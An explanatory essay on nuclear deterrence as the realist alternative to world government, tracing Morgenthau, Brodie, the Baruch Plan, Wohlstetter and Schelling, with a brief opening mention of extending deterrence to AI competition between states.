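# Nuclear deterrence as the alternative to world government, and whether AI deterrence can play the same part

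## The dilemma: a world state judged both necessary and impossible

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Governments have relied on it since the middle of the twentieth century, and scholars of international politics have used it to explain how the world might stay safe without a world government. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had persuaded many people that the world could not be safe without one. According to the international relations scholar Campbell Craig in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Albert Einstein and Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, wanted a world state at once. No world state was formed, but the United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals large enough to destroy each other and fought no open war. Many theorists concluded that the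 arsenals had kept the peace in place of a world government. In 2025 a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction extended this reasoning to states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence.

The people who argued most carefully about deterrence and world government were realists, who see world politics mainly as a struggle between states for power and security. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. Two fishing crews working the same water far from any coastguard may get on well and share the ground by habit, but if one cuts the other's nets, there is nobody to call. Hans Morgenthau, the most influential realist of the post-war years, also saw order in relations between states. *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, by the political theorist William Scheuerman,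 shows that Morgenthau thought states had kept international law in most cases for four centuries, and that he criticised writers who compared their relations to a lawless state of nature.

A world state, meaning a single political authority with a monopoly on the weapons needed to wage major war, would end anarchy. This definition adapts the sociologist Max Weber's idea that a state is whatever body holds the monopoly on legitimate force. It is fairly minimal, since such an authority could leave languages, schools and most laws to individual nations, as long as none of them kept nuclear weapons.

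Three propositions make up the dilemma:

1. As long as states live under anarchy and hold nuclear weapons, a catastrophic nuclear war will come sooner or later.
2. Only a world state can end anarchy.
3. Rival states will not create a world state.

The three claims are consistent with one another, and anyone who accepts them all must conclude that the catastrophe is coming and that the one thing able to prevent it is out of reach. Craig adds in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that attempting so large a change would itself be dangerous, because it would unsettle an international order that owes some of its stability to nuclear weapons.

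The claim that major war will eventually happen needs more support than it usually gets. Craig bases it on the standard definition of anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible. To conclude that war will happen sooner or later, one must also assume that the chance of war each year stays above some floor. If it stays at one in a hundred, the chance of avoiding war for a century is about 37 percent (0.99^100), and the chance of avoiding it for five centuries is below 1 percent. If the yearly chance instead keeps shrinking fast enough, the total risk can remain small over any length of time. Most of the later disagreement about deterrence is over which of these two cases is the real one.

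The claim that only a world state will do rests on how destructive nuclear weapons are. A few hidden missiles can decide a war, so an agency or league that can only inspect or deliberate leaves every member wondering what weapons the others have kept. The theorist Alexander Wendt describes the problem with all looser schemes as "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* gives the mild example of the European Union, which had more shared government than any other group of states but still could not stop Britain from joining the war in Iraq.

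### Morgenthau's route to the impasse

Morgenthau did not at first support world government. He was a Jewish émigré who reached the United States in 1937, and his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948) taught a generation of students to see foreign policy as a contest for power. His school, classical realism, traces power politics to both human nature and the lack of a world authority. In 1947 he described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". In the 1950s he defended the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb and was drawn to the idea of "limited" nuclear war, in which states would fight with small nuclear weapons and stop short of an all-out exchange.

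He gave that idea up as thermonuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles arrived. *Who's Afraid of Atomic Bombs?* (Grieve-Carlson, 2007), a review of Craig's book on the realists, sets out the reasoning, which uses only realist premises. A state puts its own survival above everything else, so a state that is losing a limited nuclear war will escalate rather than accept defeat, and the war will not stay limited. But an all-out thermonuclear war destroys the state that wages it, so war could no longer be the last means of saving the state, as realism had always held.

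From there he came to see a world state as necessary, though he had built his reputation on the permanence of power politics. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament amounted to establishing a world government, since only a government could verify that nobody had cheated and act against anyone who had. By 1961 he was writing that the threat of nuclear war pointed to "the merger of all national sovereignties into one world state".

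In the third edition of *Politics Among Nations* (1960), Morgenthau explained why he thought a world state was unattainable. He argued that states arm because they make conflicting claims on the world and use their weapons to press them. Disarming while those claims stand would mean giving up the contest, so "a mutually satisfactory settlement of the power contest is a precondition for disarmament". Combined with the Senate testimony, the argument runs in a circle: safety requires disarmament, disarmament requires a world government, and a world government can come only after the rivalry that made the weapons dangerous has ended. The failure of the 1946 plans for international atomic control had shown how little the United States and the Soviet Union would risk on each other's good faith, and by 1960 the Soviet Union had its own arsenal to lose.

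Morgenthau also did not expect diplomats to settle the contest between the superpowers, though he thought they could ease it. He urged the two sides to reach agreements on particular disputes, pursue arms control and behave more like the European states of the nineteenth century. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome would depend on which system better met basic human aspirations, and nobody could say when that would be decided. The contest could end sooner if the United States disarmed unilaterally and let the Soviet Union prevail, or if the West conquered the Soviet Union and imposed a world state by force. Craig reports that Morgenthau found both options unacceptable and settled for muddling through. He never worked out the idea of a world state in detail, and in the 1960s he turned his attention to the Vietnam War.

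In the 1960s, James Speer argued in the journal *World Politics* that Morgenthau's position reflected "theoretical confusion", because he called a world state ultimately necessary yet denied that one could resolve the Soviet-American conflict peacefully. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, an essay on mid-century realism and international law, includes this criticism. The two claims don't contradict each other, just as a patient can need a transplant when there is no donor. Speer's stronger objection was that Morgenthau described a world more savage than anything in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote of a war of all against all, and then prescribed the patient gradualism of John Locke. If the lust for power drives states, it is hard to see why a revival of diplomacy would ever lead them out of anarchy.

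Part of the reply is that Morgenthau's world was less Hobbesian than Speer made it. Scheuerman finds that the classical realists were open to a political order beyond the nation state, but disagreed with the enthusiasts of their day about what had to come first. They held that a government on that scale has to rest on a supranational society that already does much to bind people together. This is a second reason to believe that rival states will not build a world state, and one that would take longer to overcome. The end of the Cold War could remove the obstacle that Morgenthau stressed in 1960, but it could not by itself produce a world society.

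The political theorist Daniel Deudney suggests instead that Morgenthau held back because he feared a world tyranny and could not picture a world order that did not look like a nation state. Craig replies to the point about tyranny that Morgenthau's remark about a monster dates from 1947, before the hydrogen bomb, and that by 1960 Morgenthau was treating tyranny as the problem that the designers of a world state would have to solve. Craig favours a world state himself and so has a motive to claim Morgenthau's support, but the quoted passages support his reading.

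Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian and the other leading classical realist in America, reached nearly the same conclusion on more moral grounds. Since *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he had taught that greed and the lust for power belong to human nature. He backed the hydrogen bomb, accepted that a nuclear war might be just, and as late as 1957 supported Henry Kissinger's case for tactical weapons and limited war. But he was troubled by pre-emptive nuclear strikes and by massive retaliation, the policy of answering aggression with an all-out nuclear attack. Once he saw that limited war would not stay limited, he could no longer defend any use of nuclear weapons. He saw no safety in disarmament either, because wars would continue and one would eventually turn nuclear. Grieve-Carlson writes that logic pointed to some sort of global state, but that Niebuhr was deeply pessimistic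 about getting one. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the two men's shared conclusion to around 1960 and notes that neither could say how to bring such a state about. Both accounts rely on Craig's research, so they are not independent evidence.

### Which proposition to deny

The three propositions together entail disaster, so anyone who thinks it can be avoided must reject at least one of them. Deudney denies that only a world state can end anarchy. He proposes an extensive system of arms control and mutual restraint, modeled on the early American union, in which no state could use its weapons freely and no central power would rule. Wendt denies that states will never create a world state. He argues that peoples' struggle for recognition as equals will eventually produce one, whether or not anyone aims at it. Craig agrees with Wendt that a world state is needed, and looks to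 compromise among the great powers to bring it about.

Deterrence theorists deny that anarchy and nuclear weapons lead to catastrophic war. Kenneth Waltz, the best known of them, shared Morgenthau's doubt that a world government was on its way, but argued that nuclear weapons themselves would keep the peace. This argument dissolves the dilemma by making a world state unnecessary, so that its impossibility no longer matters much. The argument is attractive because it requires so little political change, but it depends entirely on the empirical claim that states able to destroy each other will not do so.

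### How deterrence is supposed to work

A state can deter an attack by punishment, threatening unacceptable harm afterwards, or by denial, making the attack unlikely to succeed. A speed camera deters by punishment because a fine follows, while a speed bump deters by denial because driving fast over it will not get the driver anywhere sooner. With ordinary armies the two often go together, since troops who can hold a border can also hurt whoever crosses it. Nuclear weapons separate the two. A missile defence good enough to stop a large attack would deter by denial, but no state has one, so nuclear deterrence relies on punishment. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* lists cheap decoys, jamming and extra missiles among the ways to defeat such a defence.

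The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate afterwards. Two local politicians might each keep a file of ruinous documents about the other. If each file exists only as a single copy in a desk drawer, both have a reason to break in, burn the rival's file and then publish their own. That would be a first strike, an attack meant to disarm the opponent before he can respond. But if one politician has left a copy with her solicitor, to be released if she is attacked, her rival can no longer protect himself by burning the one in her desk. She has a second-strike capability, which in the nuclear case means forces that can survive a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage.

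When both politicians have left copies with solicitors, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, better known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side can protect itself from the other's second strike. To be deterred, each needs only to prefer survival and to know that the copies exist. They can still distrust each other and want each other's ruin.

This is why mutual vulnerability could stand in for a world government. The vicious circle Morgenthau described began with mistrust, since no state would disarm without certainty that its rival had done the same. Deterrence doesn't require that certainty, because each side keeps its weapons and relies on the other's fear. But deterrence works by influencing decisions. A leader who calculates correctly will not attack, but the argument applies much less well to a faulty warning system, a panicking officer, or a government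 that will not back down from a position it has committed itself to.

Such cases keep the yearly chance of war above zero even if deterrence works as well as its advocates expect. The question is therefore whether mutual vulnerability makes the yearly chance of nuclear war low enough, for long enough, that the world can do without a world state. A good record over several decades is better evidence about how low the chance has been than about how long it will stay low, since the arsenals and the states that hold them will change. How low is low enough also depends on what one fears from a world state. Immanuel Kant wanted perpetual peace but stopped short of recommending a world state because, if it became a tyranny, its subjects would have no other country to flee to and no foreign power to help them. Someone who shares that fear will accept much more nuclear risk than Craig would.

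## 1945 to 1949: world government, atomic control or retaliation

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Robert Hutchins told an American radio audience that the atomic bomb might be "the good news of damnation", because it could frighten people into forming a world society at once instead of centuries later. He later led a committee in Chicago that drafted a constitution for a world federation. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946 that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars. If the Soviet Union refused to join, he wanted the Western powers to press it to do so, even at the risk of war, and he expected the Soviets to give way.

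Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were just as alarmed. A group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, warned in October 1945 that even a few months without a decision would prepare the world for unprecedented destruction. In 1946 a federation of atomic scientists published a book of essays called *One World or None*. Some scientists would have accepted international control of atomic energy without full world government, but they agreed with Hutchins that national armed forces could no longer keep anyone safe.

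Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), in *The Absolute Weapon*, shared most of the world federalists' beliefs about the bomb but accepted few of their conclusions. The five contributors worked with the Yale Institute of International Studies and circulated a draft in February 1946. One surviving copy is marked as the property of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff. In the chapter on international organization, Percy Corbett observed that Hiroshima had revived the federalist movement overnight, but he found very little evidence that fear had removed the obstacles to a union. "Terror is hardly the perfect basis for union," he wrote. Anthony Eden and Ernest Bevin had both spoken in the House of Commons about giving up some national sovereignty, but Washington had made no official response and *Pravda* was hostile. Australia's foreign minister objected that most peoples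 would have only a tiny voice in a world legislature.

### Why promises would not hold

In his introduction, Frederick Dunn, the institute's director, described two dilemmas facing any plan to control the bomb. First, no power stands above states to impose control, so they must accept it voluntarily. But a state that gives up its bombs relying on other states' promises is vulnerable if any of them cheats, and the more states keep the agreement, the more a state gains by secretly building bombs. Second, collective action takes time, and an atomic attack would leave almost none. A country that had to wait for an international agency to decide what to do would probably lose its cities first.

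Dunn noted that governments had kept the great majority of their treaties for 5,000 years, often at some inconvenience. But he argued that a treaty limiting atomic weapons would directly affect a state's security, and the reward for breaking it would be enormous. Inspection could help only if it were practically infallible. Otherwise it would lull the honest states into a false sense of security, and any state that doubted it might start building bombs as a precaution. The nearest precedent, the international control of narcotics, had exposed many violations but had done almost nothing about those that national authorities condoned.

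Dunn described a third dilemma: the closer states come to abolishing the bomb, the stronger the temptation to evade the agreement, because a state that secretly kept a few bombs could coerce all the others. He proposed reducing what a violator could gain. If other states kept bombs ready for immediate retaliation, a violator that attacked would lose its own cities and would gain only ruins even if it won the war. Dunn therefore saw retaliation as a way to make an agreement hold, but he wanted it alongside inspection and conciliatory diplomacy and warned against relying on it alone.

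### Brodie's case for retaliation

Bernard Brodie, who had made his name as a historian of naval technology, wrote the two military chapters. He began by arguing that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. Ten bombs of the Nagasaki type would have flattened less than a third of New York's 365 square miles, but he thought they would end the city's usefulness to the national economy.

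No adequate defence against the atomic bomb existed, and Brodie thought one was very unlikely ever to appear. Admiral Chester Nimitz had reminded the public that every weapon in history had eventually met a counter-weapon. Brodie replied that those counter-weapons had only reduced the damage, which was good enough when each shell or bomb did little harm. On 28 August 1944, the best day of the campaign against German flying bombs, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have considered the record good. To protect a city from atomic attack, a defence had to stop every bomb, so deterrence by denial was out of reach.

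Air superiority did not solve the problem either. In Brodie's example, a country that had 5,000 bombs and needed to land 500 to wipe out its enemy's industry could lose nine out of ten on the way and still succeed. He thought any great power could build a stock of that size in ten or fifteen years. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, it would also matter little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. Brodie expected other countries to be able to make the bomb within five to ten years, so the United States could not count on its monopoly or on keeping a larger stock.

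These claims suggest that the bomb favours whoever strikes first, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946) pointed out in his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation. An attacker who expects retaliation gains little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before he loses his own.

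Brodie added that retaliation did not have to be certain. A good chance of it, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance, would be enough. Simple arithmetic, which is not in his chapter, shows why. Suppose an attacker gains G if he escapes retaliation and loses L if he does not, and the probability of retaliation is p. Attacking is worth it only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means p must be smaller than G / (G + L). If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, a one-in-ten chance of retaliation is enough to make the attack not worth it. Brodie likewise wrote that the more horrible the results, the more even a marginal chance of retaliation would deter. The argument assumes that the attacker compares war with a tolerable peace. A government that expects its enemy to strike anyway would be comparing two disasters, and the same chance of retaliation might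 not deter it.

This led Brodie to his best-known conclusion, that the "first and most vital step" for American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate in kind after an attack. The military establishment had existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He was asking for a second-strike capability, though the term came later. He wanted the retaliatory force based apart from the rest of the country on many scattered reservations, with its own communications and its bombs underground. He also saw the value of a fleet armed with atomic bombs, because nobody could mark its position on a map.

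Since an attack might kill the government's leaders, Brodie wanted the commander of this force to have the authority to retaliate alone as soon as he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country. Brodie did not explain how an officer whose superiors were dead or out of reach would become certain. The arrangement makes retaliation more likely after a real attack, but it also leaves the decision to one person when mistakes are easiest to make.

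Brodie also thought the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises from which wars grow. Hitler had won territory without fighting because his opponents dreaded war, and a future aggressor could use the greater dread of atomic war in the same way, seizing one weak neighbour after another until a major war could no longer be avoided. Brodie could not rule out irresponsible or desperate rulers either, but he hoped the soldiers around such a ruler would at least know that aggression would bring heavy losses on their own country.

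In his chapter on Soviet-American relations, Arnold Wolfers doubted that the fear of retaliation would always be enough to prevent war, because dictators had recently risked immense losses when they were sure of winning. He therefore wanted to deny an attacker any hope of victory as well as threaten punishment. The Soviet Union would have to invade across an ocean or the polar regions while atomic bombs fell on its own industry, and he thought it could not count on success. If each country could deny the other hope of victory, a war would most likely lead to mutual destruction followed by stalemate, which would tempt no sane government. Wolfers suggested that a high degree of "equality in deterring power" might be the best guarantee of peace and might bring the two countries' views closer together.

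No other contributor came nearer than Wolfers to treating mutual vulnerability as good in itself, but he ranked deterrence as a third line of defence, behind the peaceful settlement of disputes and international agreements on atomic weapons. He also worried that Americans might hesitate to risk their cities for Europe or Asia once Soviet bombs could reach them, as Britain had hesitated over Czechoslovakia in 1938. If the smaller states there suspected this, they might give in to Moscow without a fight. Deterrence would then have worked between the two great powers while doing little for other countries.

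### The case against "world government right now"

William Fox, who wrote on international control, argued against the slogan "world government right now" because he thought nobody could get a world government in time. The Soviet Union could expect to be in a permanent minority in any world parliament. At the 1945 conference that founded the United Nations, it had lost a vote on inviting Argentina by 31 to 4. Fox thought the United States was not ready to give up its sovereignty either. He left open whether a world government might be desirable in the long run, and he granted that its supporters had understood sooner than most officials that the bomb was not just another weapon.

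He also asked whether a world government, if one could be created, would make people safer. A central force needs a system of justice that people accept, and he thought that acceptance depended on shared values the world did not have. The American states had far more in common when they formed a federal system, and they still fought a long civil war. He saw very little progress in replacing the danger of a world war with the danger of a worldwide civil war.

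A world federalist could reply that rebels against a true world state would have no atomic bombs, so a civil war would be far less destructive. Wolfers partly answered this when he examined a proposal by Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, to give every atomic bomb to an international police force with five bases. Wolfers pointed out that as soon as war between the United States and the Soviet Union seemed close, each would try to seize whatever bombs it could reach. The location of the bases would therefore matter much more than who legally owned the bombs. A legal monopoly would last only as long as no member state had the troops to break it, so a world state would have to strip its members of much more than their atomic bombs.

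Russell's idea of pressing the Soviet Union to join also had supporters in America, and Wolfers worked through what would happen if it were tried. If the Soviet government gave in to a threat, it would still not let foreign troops take control of its territory. It could resume work on a bomb inside the federation, and only further threats could stop it. If the United States attacked and won, it would have to occupy a huge, embittered country, and the danger would return in a worse form when the occupation ended. Fox added that the people who wanted to unify the world by force were proposing to fight immediately the war that world government was supposed to prevent.

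Corbett considered the more modest hope that the United Nations might grow into a world authority if the great powers gave up their veto in the Security Council. He wrote that the organization legally fell short of a world government because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France could veto enforcement against themselves. Abolishing the veto would remove that legal obstacle, but enforcement against a great power would still look like the start of a war, and the other members would hesitate to start one.

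Corbett also noticed that the bomb strained the right of self-defence. The United Nations Charter allows states to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs, but a state that waits for the first atomic bomb may have nothing left to defend. He thought a threat of atomic attack by a state with a stock of atomic bombs would have to count as grounds for self-defence. This rule is dangerous when both sides have them, since each could treat the other's preparations as grounds to attack.

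Fox's own proposal kept the veto but let states retaliate without a vote. The states with atomic bombs would promise by treaty to retaliate at once against any state that used one without the Security Council's permission, and they could justify the treaty as collective self-defence. This addressed Dunn's worry about time. As further safeguards, Fox wanted an inspection system, introduced step by step, and an agreement in which the powers limited their own freedom of action without giving bombs to an authority they might fear more than each other.

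### How far Brodie went in 1946

In 1946 Brodie called retaliation a first step and did not claim that it made world government unnecessary. He said he was not especially concerned whether national or international power guaranteed retaliation. He started with national power because the United States could protect its striking force by its own decision, whereas any international scheme needed other governments to agree. He warned that American defence plans should not spoil real chances of a worthwhile agreement, and he expected that weak states would still need some international protection.

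In his first chapter he asked whether war had become unlikely enough to give society "the opportunity it desperately needs to adjust its politics to its physics". He wanted people to give up narrow nationalism and thought governments should encourage this where they could, but he did not expect the bomb to bring it about soon enough to help. Retaliation was supposed to give society more time. He ended the second chapter by calling concern with national defence "obviously inadequate in itself", and wrote that such concern defeated its own purpose if it displaced efforts to eliminate war or make it rarer.

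Some of Brodie's arguments support conclusions he did not draw. He complained that the advocates of world government put their case as an ultimatum and never asked whether it was feasible. He thought that a secret monopoly, gained by a state that had evaded a ban, would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. He also expected that in a major war the bomb would be more likely to stay unused if both sides had plenty from the start than if neither had any, because in the second case the first side to build it would be enormously tempted to use it. Anyone who accepts these points has reason to prefer two armed rivals to two disarmed ones that might cheat. These arguments don't show that a world state with a secure monopoly would be worse than deterrence, and Brodie did not claim that.

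Brodie also became more hopeful about international control between the draft and the book. In February he wrote that international organization might seem "pitifully inadequate" to control the production of bombs. In the published chapter he called it premature to predict failure, citing the favourable reception of a 16 March 1946 report by a Board of Consultants to the State Department. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, credits Brodie with more foresight than anyone else about the nuclear future, despite some wrong predictions. The passages Krepon highlights include the demand for guaranteed retaliation and the hope that a well-defended country could work for "progressive improvement in world affairs".

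### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The consultants' report is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board. Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. The consultants agreed with Dunn that inspection alone would fail. The same plants could serve electricity and bombs, so if governments ran their own atomic industries, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with them. The consultants proposed that an international authority should own or manage the uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb, and that nations should keep only harmless uses. Inspectors would then only need to look for dangerous plants in national hands, because finding one would prove a violation.

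They also wanted the authority to spread its plants among many countries. A state that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no decisive lead, because other states would have plants too and time to build their own bombs. The plan relied more on early warning than on punishment for security. Spreading the plants fits Dunn's advice to reduce the cheat's reward. It also makes use of what Wolfers had seen as a weakness, that in a crisis each government would take whatever lay within its reach.

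On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He kept the international authority but added that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no great power could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Wolfers had written four months earlier that the Soviet Union had good reasons to regard the veto as essential to its security, and that an American campaign to abolish it would badly damage relations. By Corbett's reasoning, removing the veto would also have achieved little, because punishing a great power meant war whatever the voting rules were.

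Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. The veto would stay. The United States, which had the only bombs, would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Eisenhower warned Baruch that a hurried agreement to abolish atomic weapons might leave nobody able to restrain a great power that broke it, which is close to Dunn's third dilemma.

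The Soviet government had its own reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. A foreign agency would take over its uranium mines and plants and send inspectors across its territory. The Soviet Union would have to stop its bomb project, which Stalin had made a priority after Hiroshima, while the Americans kept their bombs through the transition and their knowledge permanently. The agency would answer to a body in which the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes. An American concession on the veto would probably not have saved the plan, which would still have required inspections and an end to the Soviet project.

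Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and neither would accept much risk itself. Brodie had asked for control arrangements that promised "practically 100 per cent effectiveness", because a handful of hidden bombs could dominate a disarmed world. By that standard, inspectors who caught nine violators in ten would not be good enough. Deterrence, however, could work with far less than a nine-in-ten chance of retaliation. This difference helps explain why governments that could not agree on control could live with deterrence, which did not require the other side's agreement.

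In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks dragged on until the commission suspended its work in the summer of 1949. The movement for world government outlasted the plan, though no great power took up its cause. American groups merged to form the United World Federalists in 1947, Hutchins's committee published its draft constitution in 1948, and in 1949 members of both parties in the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution in favour of world federation.

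The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than the five to ten years Brodie had estimated. Two of Wolfers's three lines of defence, the settlement of disputes and an agreement on atomic weapons, had not been achieved, which left only deterrence. The American bombers meant to retaliate stood on open airfields, although Brodie had asked for scattered underground stores.

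## 1950 to 1972: the conditions that make deterrence stable

Few commentators in the 1950s worried about bombers parked on open airfields. By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs and had aircraft to carry them, and most writers on military affairs concluded that neither would dare attack the other. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett suggested that if air power had abolished global war, the West should work out the least effort needed to keep it abolished. Albert Wohlstetter disagreed. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and had spent years studying how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground.

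Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depends on what the victim would have left after a well-planned surprise attack. He criticized optimists for comparing each side's peacetime forces instead. One old-fashioned atomic bomb could destroy a great many jets and missiles at their base, so matching the enemy weapon for weapon might not deter an attack.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside the crater. Even then, he gave each bomber only about one chance in a million of surviving the missiles aimed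 at it. The few already flying would meet an alert air defence.

Another columnist, Joseph Alsop, thought an attacker had no hope of success because he would have to hit some 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries at nearly the same moment. Wohlstetter replied that the figure was more than ten times too high. He also complained that Western writers liked to imagine Soviet bombers flying over the Arctic straight into the American radar line, and he called such plans "Western-preferred Soviet strategies".

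### What a retaliatory force has to get through

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a force must clear if it is to strike back:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a cost the country can bear, without accidents or false alarms starting a war.
2. Enough of it must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through, though the attack may have jammed their communications or destroyed their command centres.
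4. The weapons must have the range to reach the enemy. Most American bombers of the time could not fly to Soviet targets and back without landing or refuelling overseas.
5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must do enough damage even if the enemy has sheltered its people. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that strong shelters would raise the number to about 60.

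A weapon has to clear all six hurdles, and the enemy can strengthen its own forces wherever the weapon is weakest. If four in five weapons cleared each of the last five hurdles, only about a third would clear them all (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Improving a force at one hurdle also tends to weaken it at another. Submarines are hard to find, but they were also hard to send orders to. Small missiles are easier to hide but carry fewer decoys. Keeping bombers in the air protects them but is expensive, which leaves money for fewer of them. Wohlstetter used flying hours from a Senate hearing to show that about 4 percent of the American bomber force was airborne at any given time, including planes with no bombs on board, though many people believed the figure was a third.

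Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because a missile costing about $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. After allowing for missiles that miss or fail, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at roughly ten to one. His colleague William Kaufmann wrote in the same year that the requirements of deterrence were simple in principle but "exceptionally complex, expensive, and difficult to obtain" in practice, as quoted in RAND's 2008 history of its deterrence research.

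Wohlstetter's forecast of a vast increase in Soviet striking power turned out to be wrong. By late 1961, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had at most about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was far ahead, so the Soviet force was the more vulnerable one. This doesn't affect his argument about what to count, which applies to whichever side has the exposed weapons.

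### How sure an attacker has to be

Wohlstetter described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks. Turned round, the arithmetic behind Brodie's claim that even a marginal chance of retaliation would deter shows how sure an attacker must be of disarming his victim. With G as the gain from a successful strike and L as the loss from a failed one, attacking paid only if the chance of retaliation was below G / (G + L). Let d be the chance of success, meaning the chance that the victim could not retaliate with enough weapons to matter. The chance of retaliation is then 1 − d, so if we count peace as zero, attacking pays only when

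d > L / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 50/51, so the strike must succeed more than 98 percent of the time. These values are illustrative, since nobody can measure what a government would gain by disarming its rival.

Rovere's ten bombers fail this test. If each has one chance in a million of surviving, the attacker destroys them all about 99.999 percent of the time, and L would have to be about 100,000 times G to deter him. A hundred well-sheltered missiles do much better. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, he has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99^100). To raise that above 98 percent, he would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each missile. This calculation assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If they all rely on one command centre, the attacker may need to destroy only that.

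The threshold also depends on how much a successful strike would gain (G) compared with how much a failed one would lose (L). If the two are equal, the attacker needs only a better than even chance. Refraining from a strike may also be costly. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and that its leaders might one day face a disastrous local defeat, a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an American attack. If waiting has an expected cost of C, the threshold falls to (L − C) / (G + L). With G = 1, L = 50 and C = 40, a strike with a 20 percent chance of success becomes worth trying.

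The formula describes only a government that decides rationally and knows its chances fairly well. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) presents a similar model of the choice between striking and waiting. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist, warned that deterrence might still fail when the figures favoured waiting. American estimates of Soviet preferences could be wrong, circumstances could change quickly, and Soviet leaders or their subordinates might act on impulse or without authority. He thought each danger would shrink as striking looked worse compared with waiting, partly because leaders with more to lose would take more care to prevent accidents.

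### How two peaceful states can come to blows

A government might strike because it fears that the other side is about to. Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist, analysed this fear in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and either could fire in what he regards as self-defence.

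Schelling tested whether this kind of fear could drive rational players to war. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5, and a war in which both attack at once at 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that probability is 20 percent on both sides, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and planning to attack is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 percent on both sides, attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting 0.04, so both attack, although both would still prefer peace.

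The tipping point in this example is 50 percent. In general it is one minus the value of a successful surprise attack, so the less a surprise attack can achieve, the more suspicion the two sides can tolerate. Schelling was surprised to find no spiral below the tipping point. If both players know the basic probabilities and see that they are too low to justify shooting, neither has to worry about what the other thinks he thinks.

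He did find a spiral when he added an imperfect warning system. A radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with given equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will accept more false alarms and so become more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. Its rival then has more to fear and becomes quicker to react. Both governments may respond sensibly to what they see and still end up in more danger than if both had been slower to shoot. Agreeing on restraint is hard because neither can observe how the other would interpret its radar in an emergency.

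A third party could exploit the same weakness. Schelling cites the Australian theorist Arthur Lee Burns, who studied how one state might provoke a war between two others with an attack whose source was unclear.

The remedy is to make waiting less dangerous. If a country's forces can survive an attack, it can wait when a warning is doubtful, and its rival has less reason to fear a mistake. This gives each side an interest in the other's safety. Schelling compared the two countries to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a state might help pay for its enemy's warning system.

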